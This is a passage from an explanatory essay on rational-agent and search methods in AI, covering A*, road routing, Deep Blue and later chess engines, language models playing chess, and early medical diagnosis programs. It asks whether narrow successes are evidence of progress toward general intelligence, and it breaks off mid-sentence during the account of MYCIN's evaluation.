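# What rational-agent and search methods have delivered, and whether narrow success is evidence of progress toward general intelligence

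## Rational agents, search, and what would count as evidence

For most of the history of artificial intelligence, researchers built programs for one kind of task at a time, such as playing a board game, proving theorems or planning a route. In many of these programs, a person specified what counted as success, and the program searched the possible actions for those that best achieved it. *1.2 A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of an online textbook at artint.info, gives early examples. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, built in 1952, beat the Connecticut state champion in 1961. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, from 1956, discovered proofs in propositional logic. Other programs of the 1960s and 1970s solved algebra problems stated in English or discussed a simulated world of toy blocks, always within a restricted vocabulary.

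In 1976 Newell and Simon also made the much broader claim that a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that stores symbols and manipulates them by rule, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (quoted in Lassiter and Bent's 2026 survey, *Defining AI Agents*). People still dispute whether success at single tasks supports such a broad claim. The dispute is hard to follow without some idea of what these programs compute and how much one success should change anyone's mind.

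### Rational agents and expected utility

In the textbook sense, an agent is anything that receives observations and acts on them. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University, which follow the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that perceives where it is and whether the floor there is dirty, and can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. For every possible sequence of observations, a rational agent selects the action with the best expected result by a stated performance measure, given those observations and whatever knowledge its designers built in. The definition does not require the agent to think. Russell and Subramanian write in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that what an agent does is the first concern. They also place the performance measure outside the agent. It defines the problem the designer has to solve, and the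 agent's program need not represent it.

The word "agent" is now used more loosely. Lassiter and Bent found no widely accepted definition and compared those of two companies. OpenAI's covers systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's covers systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Neither definition requires a system to choose the best action by some measure, so a product can meet either one without being a rational agent in the older sense.

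Actions often have uncertain results, and decision theory has a standard way to score them. The expected utility of an action A is the value of each possible outcome o, weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent does A, and summed:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A designer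 who wants a rational agent therefore has to specify how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how the outcomes rank.

artint.info's *9.1 Preferences and Utility* presents a theorem that gives one reason to maximise expected value. If an agent's preferences obey six axioms (one is transitivity: an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z), then real numbers exist that measure how much it values each outcome, and the expected value of those numbers correctly ranks its uncertain prospects. Philosophers have disputed whether all rational preferences can be represented this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four sources of trouble: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. These problems rarely matter when designing a checkers program,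 because the rules of the game already fix what a win is worth, but they become practical when someone has to assign a number to a patient's pain.

### Why perfect rationality is out of reach

Working out which action has the highest expected utility takes time, and the situation can change in the meantime. An essay in the online magazine Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

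Russell and Subramanian state the difficulty exactly. Let f be an agent function, a complete rule that assigns an action to every possible history of observations, and let V(f, **E**) be the expected utility that f earns across a set of environments **E**. The perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest value among all functions:

f_opt = argmax over all f of V(f, **E**)

The problem with "all f" is that only some functions are feasible on a given machine M, meaning that some program running on M produces the required action at the required moment. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which only requires that a program produce the answer eventually. In chess, a program that examined every line of play to its end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long. Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational, because it eventually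 returns what would have been the best choice when it started. They considered having the program also optimise how it spends its computing time. That does not solve the problem, because choosing the best computations to run is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original decision.

Their replacement is bounded optimality. The designer searches over the programs l that can run on M, and leaves unattainable functions out of the comparison:

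l_opt = argmax over programs l on M of V(l, M, **E**)

A machine with finite speed and memory always has a best program, or a small group of equivalent best programs, because it can run only a finite set of them, as Russell (2017) explained in *Defining Intelligence*. Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality" was a forerunner of this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes it as a call to replace the perfectly rational actor of economics with one that has the information and computing capacity of a real organism. Simon mostly studied agents that stop at the first option that meets a preset standard. Russell and Subramanian object that his work gave no general account of which design is best.

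A calculation in their paper illustrates the standard. A machine has three procedures for choosing an action. The quickest takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, the next takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and when it falls, the machine acts on the best answer it has. If it runs the procedures from quickest to slowest, it finishes the first at 2 seconds and the second at 7. The deadline falls between those times with probability 0.5 and after both with probability 0.3, so the expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the slowest procedure, which gives the best answer, has a lower expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

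Knowing that a best program exists does not help anyone find it. Russell and Subramanian proved their results for simple machines of this kind, using an automated mail sorter as the illustration, and conceded that they could not name the bounded-optimal chess program for a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. They also proposed that AI as a whole is usefully described as the study of bounded optimality, but added that this claim might or might not stand the test of time. The designer chooses the set **E**, which matters for any argument about general intelligence because if **E** contains only games of chess, a program can be as good as the machine allows and useless for everything else.

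### Search and the A* algorithm

If every action has a known result and the agent only has to reach a goal by the shortest path, maximising expected utility comes down to finding that path. For uncertain results, researchers use Markov decision processes, which attach a probability to each possible next state. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and a goal is a state, or a set of states, that the agent wants to reach. An action leads from one state to another and adds to the path's length, which can represent distance, time or money. Search means generating and comparing possible sequences of actions. The number of sequences grows very fast as they get longer. With ten actions available at every step, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty steps. A search program therefore needs guidance about where to look, and it usually gets it from a heuristic, a quick estimate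 of how far a state is from the goal.

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, showed how to use such estimates without giving up the guarantee of a cheapest path. Their algorithm, A* (pronounced "A star"), scores each state n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. The algorithm keeps a list of open states, those it has reached but not yet expanded. It repeatedly takes the open state with the lowest f. If that state is a goal, it stops. If not, it expands the state, which means that it generates the neighbours, computes their scores and adds them to the list.

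A map has four places, A, B, C and G. The road from A to B has length 2, A to C has length 4, B to G has length 7 and C to G has length 3. A traveller at A wants to reach G, and the heuristic gives h(A) = 6, h(B) = 6, h(C) = 3 and h(G) = 0. A* expands A and scores its neighbours: B gets 2 + 6 = 8, and C gets 4 + 3 = 7. It then expands C, which puts G on the list at 7 + 0 = 7. G now has the lowest score on the list, so the search ends with the route A–C–G, which has length 7. A* never expands B, because B's score of 8 means that no route through B can be shorter than 8.

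Dijkstra's algorithm, an older method, always expands the open state nearest to the start. In the terms of Weld and Fox's lecture slides, it is the same kind of search with f = g. On this map it expands B first, since B is 2 away and C is 4, and finds a route to G of length 9. It then expands C and finds the route of length 7. Both algorithms return the shorter route, but A* does less work.

The guarantee depends on the heuristic never overestimating. Suppose the shortest route has length c. Until the search finishes, some state on that route is always on the open list with its correct g, and because h does not overestimate, that state's score is at most c. A goal reached by a longer route is scored at that route's full length, which is more than c. The algorithm takes the lowest score first, so it cannot accept the longer route while the shortest one is still open. The proof also needs each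 state to have a finite number of neighbours and every step to be longer than some fixed positive amount, or the search might never end. In the four-place map, if h(C) were 6, double the true distance, C would score 10. A* would then expand B at 8, add G to the list at 9, and stop there with a route 2 longer than the shortest.

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also proved, under a mild assumption about the heuristic, that A* expands the smallest number of states needed to guarantee an optimal path. With h set to 0 everywhere, A* is Dijkstra's algorithm, and the closer h comes to the true distance from below, the fewer states A* has to expand. artint.info's *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search* describes the usual way to find a good heuristic, which is to drop some of the problem's constraints and solve the easier problem that is left. For example, straight-line distance divided by maximum speed never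 overestimates travel time, because a driver who has to follow the roads can't arrive sooner than one who goes straight to the destination at top speed. Someone has to devise such an estimate for each new problem. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael listed telephone traffic, mazes, printed circuits and theorem-proving among the possible uses of path-finding, but their own heuristic, the airline distance between cities, doesn't help with proving theorems.

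Road navigation does most of its computation before anyone asks for a route. One technique, contraction hierarchies, ranks all the junctions on the map by importance and removes them one at a time. *Shortest Path and Distance Queries on Road Networks* (2012) explains that the technique adds shortcuts during this process, each standing for two stretches of road that met at a removed junction. A later query searches the enlarged map from both ends. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015), a survey, gives average query times on one processor core for a map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. Dijkstra's algorithm took 2.2 seconds and scanned 9.3 million junctions. Contraction hierarchies took 110 microseconds and scanned 280 junctions, after five minutes of preparation. Hub labels, a method that stores precomputed distance information for every junction, took 0.56 microseconds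 but needed 18.8 gibibytes of storage, compared with 0.4 for contraction hierarchies. All these methods are exact, so the faster ones are no less accurate. The queries returned the length of the shortest route without the list of roads, and they ignored turn costs. Contraction hierarchies slow down when the map includes turns or when the user wants the shortest distance instead of the shortest time.

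### Narrow and general

A narrow system performs well on one task or family of tasks and cannot take on others without help. General intelligence is the ability to perform, or learn to perform, a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

The phrase "or learn to perform" obscures a disagreement about what makes a system general. Some people look at how many things it can already do, while others look at how it copes with something new. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Other definitions barely involve breadth. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1983 proposal by Jon Doyle that AI is the computational study of rational behaviour. This in effect equates rationality with intelligence, and a very narrow program can behave rationally within its one task. A claim that some system is "a step toward general intelligence" may be true under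 one of these definitions and false under another, so it means little without a stated definition.

Generality also comes in degrees. A route planner that handles cars and bicycles is more general than one that handles only cars, though neither can draft a letter. Counting tasks doesn't settle how general a program is, because the count depends on how the tasks are divided. For example, fast shortest-path programs also match drivers with passengers, rank restaurants by travel time and help decide where to put charging stations. A transport engineer might count these as three applications, but they could also be treated as a single mathematical problem.

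A general method is also easy to confuse with a general system. A* has been general since 1968 in the sense that it runs on any problem someone can describe in terms of states, actions and costs. But each program built with it is narrow, because people wrote its problem description and heuristic for one purpose. Newell and Simon's claim was about a class of machines, so one machine's success at one task is only indirect evidence about it, and we need a way to measure how strong that evidence is.

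### How much a success should change a belief

Probability theory supplies one. The likelihood ratio of an observation is the probability of seeing it if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. It measures the strength of the evidence, and it enters the calculation in a simple way:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose somebody gives a 10 percent chance to the hypothesis that a general method is near, having set a date for "near" and a definition of "general". The odds are 1 to 9. A program then succeeds at a hard task. If the success had probability 0.9 given that a general method is near, and 0.8 given that it is not, the likelihood ratio is 1.125. The odds become 1 to 8, and the belief rises from 10 percent to about 11. If the second probability was 0.1 instead of 0.8, the ratio is 9, the odds become even,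 and the belief rises to 50 percent. The two results differ only because of how likely the program was to succeed if a general method was not near.

In the same example, success has probability 0.9 if a general method is near and 0.8 if it is not, so failure has probability 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. A failure would therefore have halved the odds that a general method is near, lowering the belief from 10 percent to about 5. Someone who expected success in either case learns little from it, and would have learned rather more from a failure.

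Many weak observations can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Ten independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would multiply the odds by about 3.2 and raise a belief from 10 percent to about 27 percent. But successes in AI are often not independent. If ten programs all use the same search algorithm on tasks chosen to suit it, the first two or three successes make the rest likely, and multiplying all ten ratios overstates the evidence.

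Nobody can look these probabilities up. People who agree on every fact about a program may still disagree on whether its success had probability 0.8 or 0.1 in a world without a general method, and much of the argument over narrow success is a disagreement about that one number. The details of a case can narrow the range, and three questions bring out the details that count:

- What did the system deliver, in a test or in daily use?
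- What did people have to supply, such as the statement of the problem, the measure of success, the heuristic, the data or the hardware?
- What carried over to other tasks, and how much new work did that take?

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a system's success would be with a general method and without one. The more knowledge and engineering people supplied for that one task, the more probable success is without a general method, and the closer the ratio is to 1. The ratio is higher if the system also succeeds on a wide range of other tasks with little new work.

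Road routing is a useful test case. Its methods find exact answers on a continental map up to millions of times faster than Dijkstra's algorithm, the basic method. People supplied the map, an average speed for each of its 13 categories of road, and decades of work on which kinds of preprocessing speed up the search. Some of this carried over to other applications, such as ride sharing. But *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* reports that most of the techniques are hardly faster than Dijkstra's algorithm on some other kinds of network, because they exploit features particular to roads. Researchers developed different models and new algorithms even for trains and buses, because these run to a timetable and passengers must weigh arrival time against the number of changes. Engineers would very probably have achieved all this whether or not a general method was near, so the likelihood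 ratio for road routing is close to 1.

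## Chess: Deep Blue and the programs that followed

Researchers treated chess as a test of machine intelligence long before any program played it well. In a 1958 paper, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Around the same time, Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing, but it took almost forty. Other founders of the field, including Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, also worked on computer chess. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) describes a hope that advances in the game would spur developments in other fields.

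The 1958 claim implies that a program could hardly reach champion level without a method that also works for thinking in general, so a champion program would be strong evidence of such a method.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A* plans for a traveller who makes every choice. In chess, an opponent makes half the choices and wants the opposite result. The minimax rule deals with this by assuming that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program. If V(s) is the value of position s to the program, then

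V(s) = the highest V among the next positions, if the program is to move

V(s) = the lowest V among the next positions, if the opponent is to move

The program scores the positions at the ends of the lines it has examined and works backwards from them to the current position.

Suppose the program can move left or right. The opponent has two replies to the left move, leading to positions worth 3 and 5 to the program. The opponent would choose the 3, so moving left is worth 3. The program then turns to the right move and finds that the opponent's first reply leads to a position worth 2. It can stop there, because the opponent can hold the right move to 2 or less and the program already has a move worth 3. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two numbers the program keeps as it searches, alpha and beta, which record the best result each side can already count on. The program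 still ends up with a move as good as the one it would have found by examining everything.

How much alpha-beta reduces the work depends on the order in which it searches moves. If the program had started with the right-hand move, it would have had no 3 to compare with the 2 and would have had to examine every reply. A chess position offers about 40 moves, so looking ahead six plies (a ply is one move by one side) leads to 40^6, or about 4.1 billion, final positions. If the program always tried the best move first, alpha-beta would need to examine only about 128,000 of them, and the same amount of computing would let it search twice as deep. No program can order its moves that well, since it would then not need to search, but good guesses achieve much of the reduction.

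### Evaluation functions and the horizon effect

Six plies are only three moves by each player, and most games last far longer, so the search usually ends before the winner is clear. The program therefore uses an evaluation function to estimate the value of the positions where it stops. A very simple one counts 1 for each pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for the queen, and subtracts the opponent's total from the program's. Better ones add terms for things like the safety of the king, and multiply each term by a weight for its importance.

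An evaluation function in chess plays roughly the same role as a heuristic in A*. A* can guarantee an optimal solution, but a chess search that stops before the end of the game can only be as reliable as its estimates.

Those estimates go wrong in a characteristic way, which Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in 1973. Suppose a program that searches six plies ahead finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth ply. If it gives up a rook first, the loss of the queen moves back to the eighth ply, beyond the program's search. The program scores losing a rook as better than losing a queen, so it sacrifices the rook and then loses the queen as well.

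Programmers reduce the problem with quiescence search, which continues past the normal limit wherever captures or checks are still pending. Without it, a program that stops searching just after its queen takes a defended knight would score the position as a knight ahead, although the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Quiescence search makes such errors rarer, but it can still miss some threats that take many quiet moves to carry out.

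### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of work in the 1980s at Carnegie Mellon University, where Feng-hsiung Hsu designed a chip that generated chess moves. The first machine built around it, ChipTest, searched about 500,000 positions a second. Its successor, Deep Thought, searched about 700,000, and in 1988 it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Hsu and Murray Campbell then moved to IBM, where Joseph Hoane joined them.

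Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 on an IBM RS/6000 SP, a commercial parallel computer with 30 nodes. Each node carried 16 special chess chips, 480 in all. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, gives the speed of one chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The machine could in principle search about a billion positions a second, but it usually searched between 100 and 200 million, because dividing an alpha-beta search among many processors without leaving some of them idle is hard. The ordinary processors searched the first part of each line in software, and the chips searched the last few plies.

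The chips also held the evaluation function, which recognised about 8,000 patterns. The designers aimed to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and then to add terms for every known weakness of computer players. They chose most of the patterns and weights by hand. To save time, a chip first computed a quick score from the most important terms, then computed the slower ones only if they could still affect the result.

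Deep Blue used stored chess knowledge as well as calculation during play. Grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin, prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and the machine also drew on statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games. Its endgame tables gave the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces and for some with six.

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. Deep Blue won the 1997 match 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. The result surprised computer scientists too. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, recalls telling his introductory AI class the year before that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. He also remarks on how many people rushed to say that the win had no bearing on the future of AI. The papers from a workshop that year, published as AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*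 (1997), included "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

Deep Blue's win was little evidence that a general method was near, even though McDermott, an expert, had thought it unlikely. The machine won with an exact search procedure known since the 1950s, a great deal of hardware, and chess knowledge that people had entered by hand. Nothing in it could learn another game. McDermott had underestimated how far this combination would go, and Newell, Shaw and Simon had apparently done the same when they tied success at chess to the core of the intellect. Deep Blue showed that a champion chess program needed no general method, so the win was about as likely whether or not such a method was near, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

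Some of Deep Blue's parts had uses outside chess. IBM already sold the RS/6000 SP to scientific and business customers, and it later credited Deep Blue's architecture with a role in financial modelling, data mining and drug research. If so, experience in dividing a large computation among many processors carried over to other fields. The chess chips and the 8,000 patterns were used only for chess. IBM retired the machine after the match, and its two racks are now in museums.

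### McCarthy's complaint

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought the field had wasted much of what chess could have taught it. He liked to repeat the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's 1965 remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists had learned a great deal from fruit flies, which are cheap and breed fast, and chess might serve AI in the same way. In a draft paper, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had taken on more of the characteristics of a sport and a business. He returned to the point in *AI as Sport*, a book review he wrote for *Science* a few weeks after Deep Blue's win. McCarthy (1997) wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on racing their flies. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

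McCarthy named three things that human players do and that programs would need to do to solve problems harder than chess. First, people consider only a few promising moves in each position. Programs did this too until about 1969, when programmers found that examining every move gave better results. Second, people apply what they learn in one position to similar ones. An early Soviet program did something similar, rejecting a move that had proved bad in a parallel position unless there was a new reason to consider it. Programmers later abandoned the idea, and according to McCarthy, their programs spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times each.

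His third example was that people divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse each part before considering how they interact. To show why this matters, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought human players would do almost as well as on the normal board, whereas programs would face so many moves that they could no longer search deeply.

McCarthy proposed limiting the computing power in tournaments, for instance to one second per move on a single model of personal computer. Programmers would then have to find better ideas because they could not rely on faster hardware. He also thought research funders shared the blame. In the 1970s he had told a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to the recognition of complex patterns in general. The manager accepted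 the argument but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support.

There is a good case on the other side, and part of it comes from McCarthy, who conceded that programs played better without the early kind of pruning, which had sometimes thrown out good moves. This was an unwelcome finding, but it did show something about search, namely that a fast enough machine does better with a complete search than with unreliable judgement about what to leave out. Alpha-beta also works for any two-player game in which both sides see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta combined search with very large endgame tables to prove in 2007 that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Kolasani and colleagues observe that some algorithms from computer chess have succeeded elsewhere, although the engines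 themselves are tailored to chess and cannot generalise.

The two positions are largely compatible. Computer chess produced real advances in search, but McCarthy objected that it stopped producing the advances he most wanted, in understanding how people manage with so little calculation. His objection supports treating Deep Blue's win as weak evidence of progress toward general intelligence. It does not show that chess was a poor choice of problem, and McCarthy continued to recommend it.

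### Chess engines after Deep Blue

Progress after 1997 soon made special chess hardware unnecessary. Hsu calculated that a redesigned chip could search about 30 million positions a second, which might let a desktop computer defeat the world champion. But software running on ordinary computers reached that level first. When Vladimir Kramnik was preparing to play the program Deep Fritz in about 2001, he went through the 1997 match games with Fritz running on a laptop and was surprised to find that it played better than Deep Blue. Kasparov wrote in a later essay that a smartphone app can now be stronger than the machine that beat him.

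The best-known current engine, the open-source program Stockfish, still uses alpha-beta. It brings back some of the selectivity that McCarthy wanted. It searches unpromising moves less deeply or skips them, and goes deeper where the first look turns out to have been wrong. Its developers work under something like the limits he proposed. They test each change in thousands of very fast games on ordinary computers and keep it only if the new version scores better. But they are aiming for playing strength, and nothing in Stockfish corresponds to the human habit of dividing the board into parts.

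The largest change since Deep Blue is in the evaluation function. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, a program whose numerical weights come from training on examples, and in 2023 they removed the hand-written evaluation. The network takes as input which piece stands on which square, relative to the king, and returns a score. A move changes only a few of the inputs, so the engine can usually update the first layer, by far the largest, with a few additions and subtractions instead of recomputing it. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate millions of positions during a search on an ordinary processor. Its training examples are positions that engines have already scored, often after searching them.

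Yu Nasu invented this kind of network in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. To adapt it for chess, other programmers had to define new inputs and train the network again on chess positions. So there was some transfer, but it was between similar games and relied on people to make the changes.

Leela Chess Zero, another open-source engine, follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela uses a much larger network and searches far fewer positions. Both designs still combine search with an evaluation of the positions reached, as Deep Blue did, but training has replaced most of the work that Deep Blue's designers did by hand. People now supply the rules, the search program, the network's structure and a great deal of computing power.

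### Language models playing chess

Unlike chess programs, language models learn mainly from text and are meant to do thousands of different tasks, including chess. People might expect a program that could already write essays and computer code to play at least a decent game.

Kolasani and colleagues tested this with an opponent that picks its moves at random from the legal ones. In each position, a language model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of the legal moves, or make a move. It saw no record of earlier moves. It lost the game if it made three invalid attempts in one turn of the exchange, or used ten turns without moving. Every model played 30 games as Black. The researchers compared 15 reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with 29 others. The average results, as percentages of games, were:

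| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4 | 0.7 |
| Drawn | 30.2 | 24.6 |
| Lost by failing to follow instructions | 24.4 | 71.9 |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0 | 2.8 |

When both players move at random, White wins about one game in ten, so the models without reasoning training won less often than a random player would have. They usually failed because they didn't produce a valid move, even though they could request a list of legal moves, and they were rarely outplayed. One reasoning model, OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting, won all 30 games.

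To measure playing strength, the researchers then matched some of the better models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill, and estimated their Elo ratings. In the Elo system, the expected score of a player rated R against an opponent rated S is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal players expect 0.5, and a player rated 400 points below the opponent expects about 0.09. The strongest model in this part of the study, o3 at its low setting, came out at about 758 on a scale based on the website chess.com. That is slightly above the average there and far below master level. Against an opponent rated 1375, the highest level the researchers used, the formula gives it an expected score of about 0.03.

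Longer reasoning did help. OpenAI's o4-mini at medium effort blundered on 4.2 percent of its moves, while GPT-4.1-mini, which has no reasoning training, blundered on 31.3 percent. A blunder here is a move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by 30 percentage points or more. But results varied widely with the format of the conversation and the prompt, which should not matter to a player who understands the position.

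Models made illegal moves in other tests too. *ChessArena* (2025) gave nearly all its models a list of legal moves because they could not play effectively without one, and several still chose illegal moves more than 5 percent of the time. But four models, including o3, remained competent in a blindfold version, in which a player has to track the position from the moves alone.

*Game Arena* (2026) tested models available in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in chess with a rating of 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 1297. These ratings apply only within this test, so they can't be compared with the 758 for o3 or with human ratings. The weaker models made more illegal moves as the games went on, which is consistent with them handling familiar openings better than positions nobody has written about. All the models favoured the Sicilian Defence, a very common opening,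 so the researchers added a version that tests them on other openings. Google DeepMind and Kaggle run Game Arena jointly, and The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Google's own models led all its rankings.

By then the strongest models could often get through a whole game. In an informal game in 2026 against a human amateur, GPT-5.5 played without tools from a written record of the moves and the current position. It escaped from one apparent blunder with a tactic, then lost a piece and was mated on move 27. Newer models may well be stronger. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which covers other games such as Lines of Action, rates GPT-6 Astra at 693 and GPT-5.5 at 457 in one set of results. But the gains are uneven. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 994 in the same set but 0 in another, where the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 268.

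*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), however, presents QUEEN, a language model that plays at grandmaster level and explains its moves in English. Its developers connected a language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, which reads the board and passes its internal results to the language model. They suggest that the same method could work in robotics and computer use, wherever a specialised system performs well but cannot explain itself. The method would need such a system in each field, and the one for chess came from years of work on chess engines.

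## Medical diagnosis: decision support that matched experts and was seldom used

Unlike a chess player, who can see the whole board, a doctor usually has to act on incomplete information. Getting more through a blood test or a scan costs money, takes time and may carry risks. By the late 1960s, researchers were writing programs for this kind of decision. In controlled comparisons over the next two decades, some of these programs did about as well as specialists or better, but few doctors ever used them.

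### Acute abdominal pain in Leeds

AAPhelp was one of the first programs to reach a hospital ward. The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues developed it at Leeds University to diagnose acute abdominal pain. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems*, a survey, dates it to 1971. The program chose among seven explanations, including appendicitis, a perforated ulcer and "non-specific" pain with no identifiable cause.

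The Leeds program used Bayes' theorem, which updates the odds of a diagnosis by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio. To take an example with invented figures, suppose one in eight patients who arrive with abdominal pain has appendicitis, so the odds are 1 to 7. One patient's pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen. If this happens in 60 percent of patients with appendicitis and 10 percent of the others, the likelihood ratio is 6 and the odds become 6 to 7. The patient also has no fever, which is true of 30 percent of patients with appendicitis and 60 percent of the others. That ratio is 0.5, so the odds fall to 3 to 7, a probability of 0.3. The program made the same kind of calculation for all seven possible diagnoses, using many more findings.

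Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent among patients with the same disease. Some findings, such as fever and a high white-cell count, may often occur together. De Dombal's group accepted this error because the alternative was to estimate a probability for every combination of findings.

In 1972 the group reported in the *British Medical Journal* on a trial with 304 patients. They did not select the patients, and they ran the program while each patient was still in the hospital's care. The program's diagnosis was correct in 91.8 percent of cases, compared with 79.6 percent for the most senior doctor who saw the patient. In a companion study of 472 patients, the program was more accurate than the doctors when it used frequencies from the records of 600 earlier patients, but often less accurate than doctors working alone when it used six clinicians' estimates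 of the same frequencies.

### Deciding whether to operate

If a patient has a 0.3 probability of appendicitis, the surgeon still has to weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of operating on a healthy patient. According to *A hybrid decision support model to discover informative knowledge*, the appendix perforates in 17 to 20 percent of appendicitis cases, and some patients develop severe complications while their surgeons wait for more evidence.

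Suppose the surgeon rates the possible results from 0 to 100:

| | Patient has appendicitis | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | 90 | 80 |
| Wait | 20 | 100 |

The expected utilities are

Operate: 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 80 = 83

Wait: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 76

The surgeon should operate, even though the patient is probably well, because waiting is much worse than operating if the patient is ill. If p is the probability of appendicitis, operating scores 80 + 10p and waiting scores 100 − 80p. The two scores are equal when p is 2/9, or about 0.22, and the surgeon should wait if p is lower.

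The same numbers give the value of a test. A perfect test would let the surgeon operate on exactly the patients who are ill, for an expected utility of 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 100 = 97. This is 14 more than the expected utility of operating without the test, so the surgeon should not accept a cost, risk or delay worth more than 14 on this scale.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a scan detects 90 percent of appendicitis cases and correctly clears 80 percent of the other patients. If the surgeon operates only after a positive scan, the expected utility is 92.1, and the scan is worth 9.1. Now suppose a weaker test detects 60 percent of cases and clears 50 percent of the other patients. After a negative result, the probability of appendicitis is still about 0.26, so the surgeon should operate whatever the result. This test is worth nothing, even though it changes the probability, because it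 can't change the decision.

Someone still has to supply the four values in the table. A patient who is very afraid of surgery might assign lower values to operating, which would raise the threshold above 0.22.

### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics to doctors treating serious infections. It was a rule-based expert system, built from several hundred if-then rules that its developers had drawn up with specialists. One rule concerned bacteria found in the blood. If the sample came from a normally sterile site and the infection had probably entered through the gut, the rule supported identifying the organism as *Bacteroides*, with a strength of 0.7. MYCIN worked backwards from the question of what to treat. It searched for rules that could answer the question, then for the facts those rules needed, and prompted the doctor for any it could not work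 out.

The strengths, called certainty factors, were not probabilities. If two rules supported the same organism with strengths of 0.7 and 0.4, MYCIN combined them as 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. The developers decided against Bayesian analysis for the part that chose the drugs because they wanted MYCIN's reasoning to look familiar to physicians.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked the cases. For each case, the researchers collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated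 all the prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

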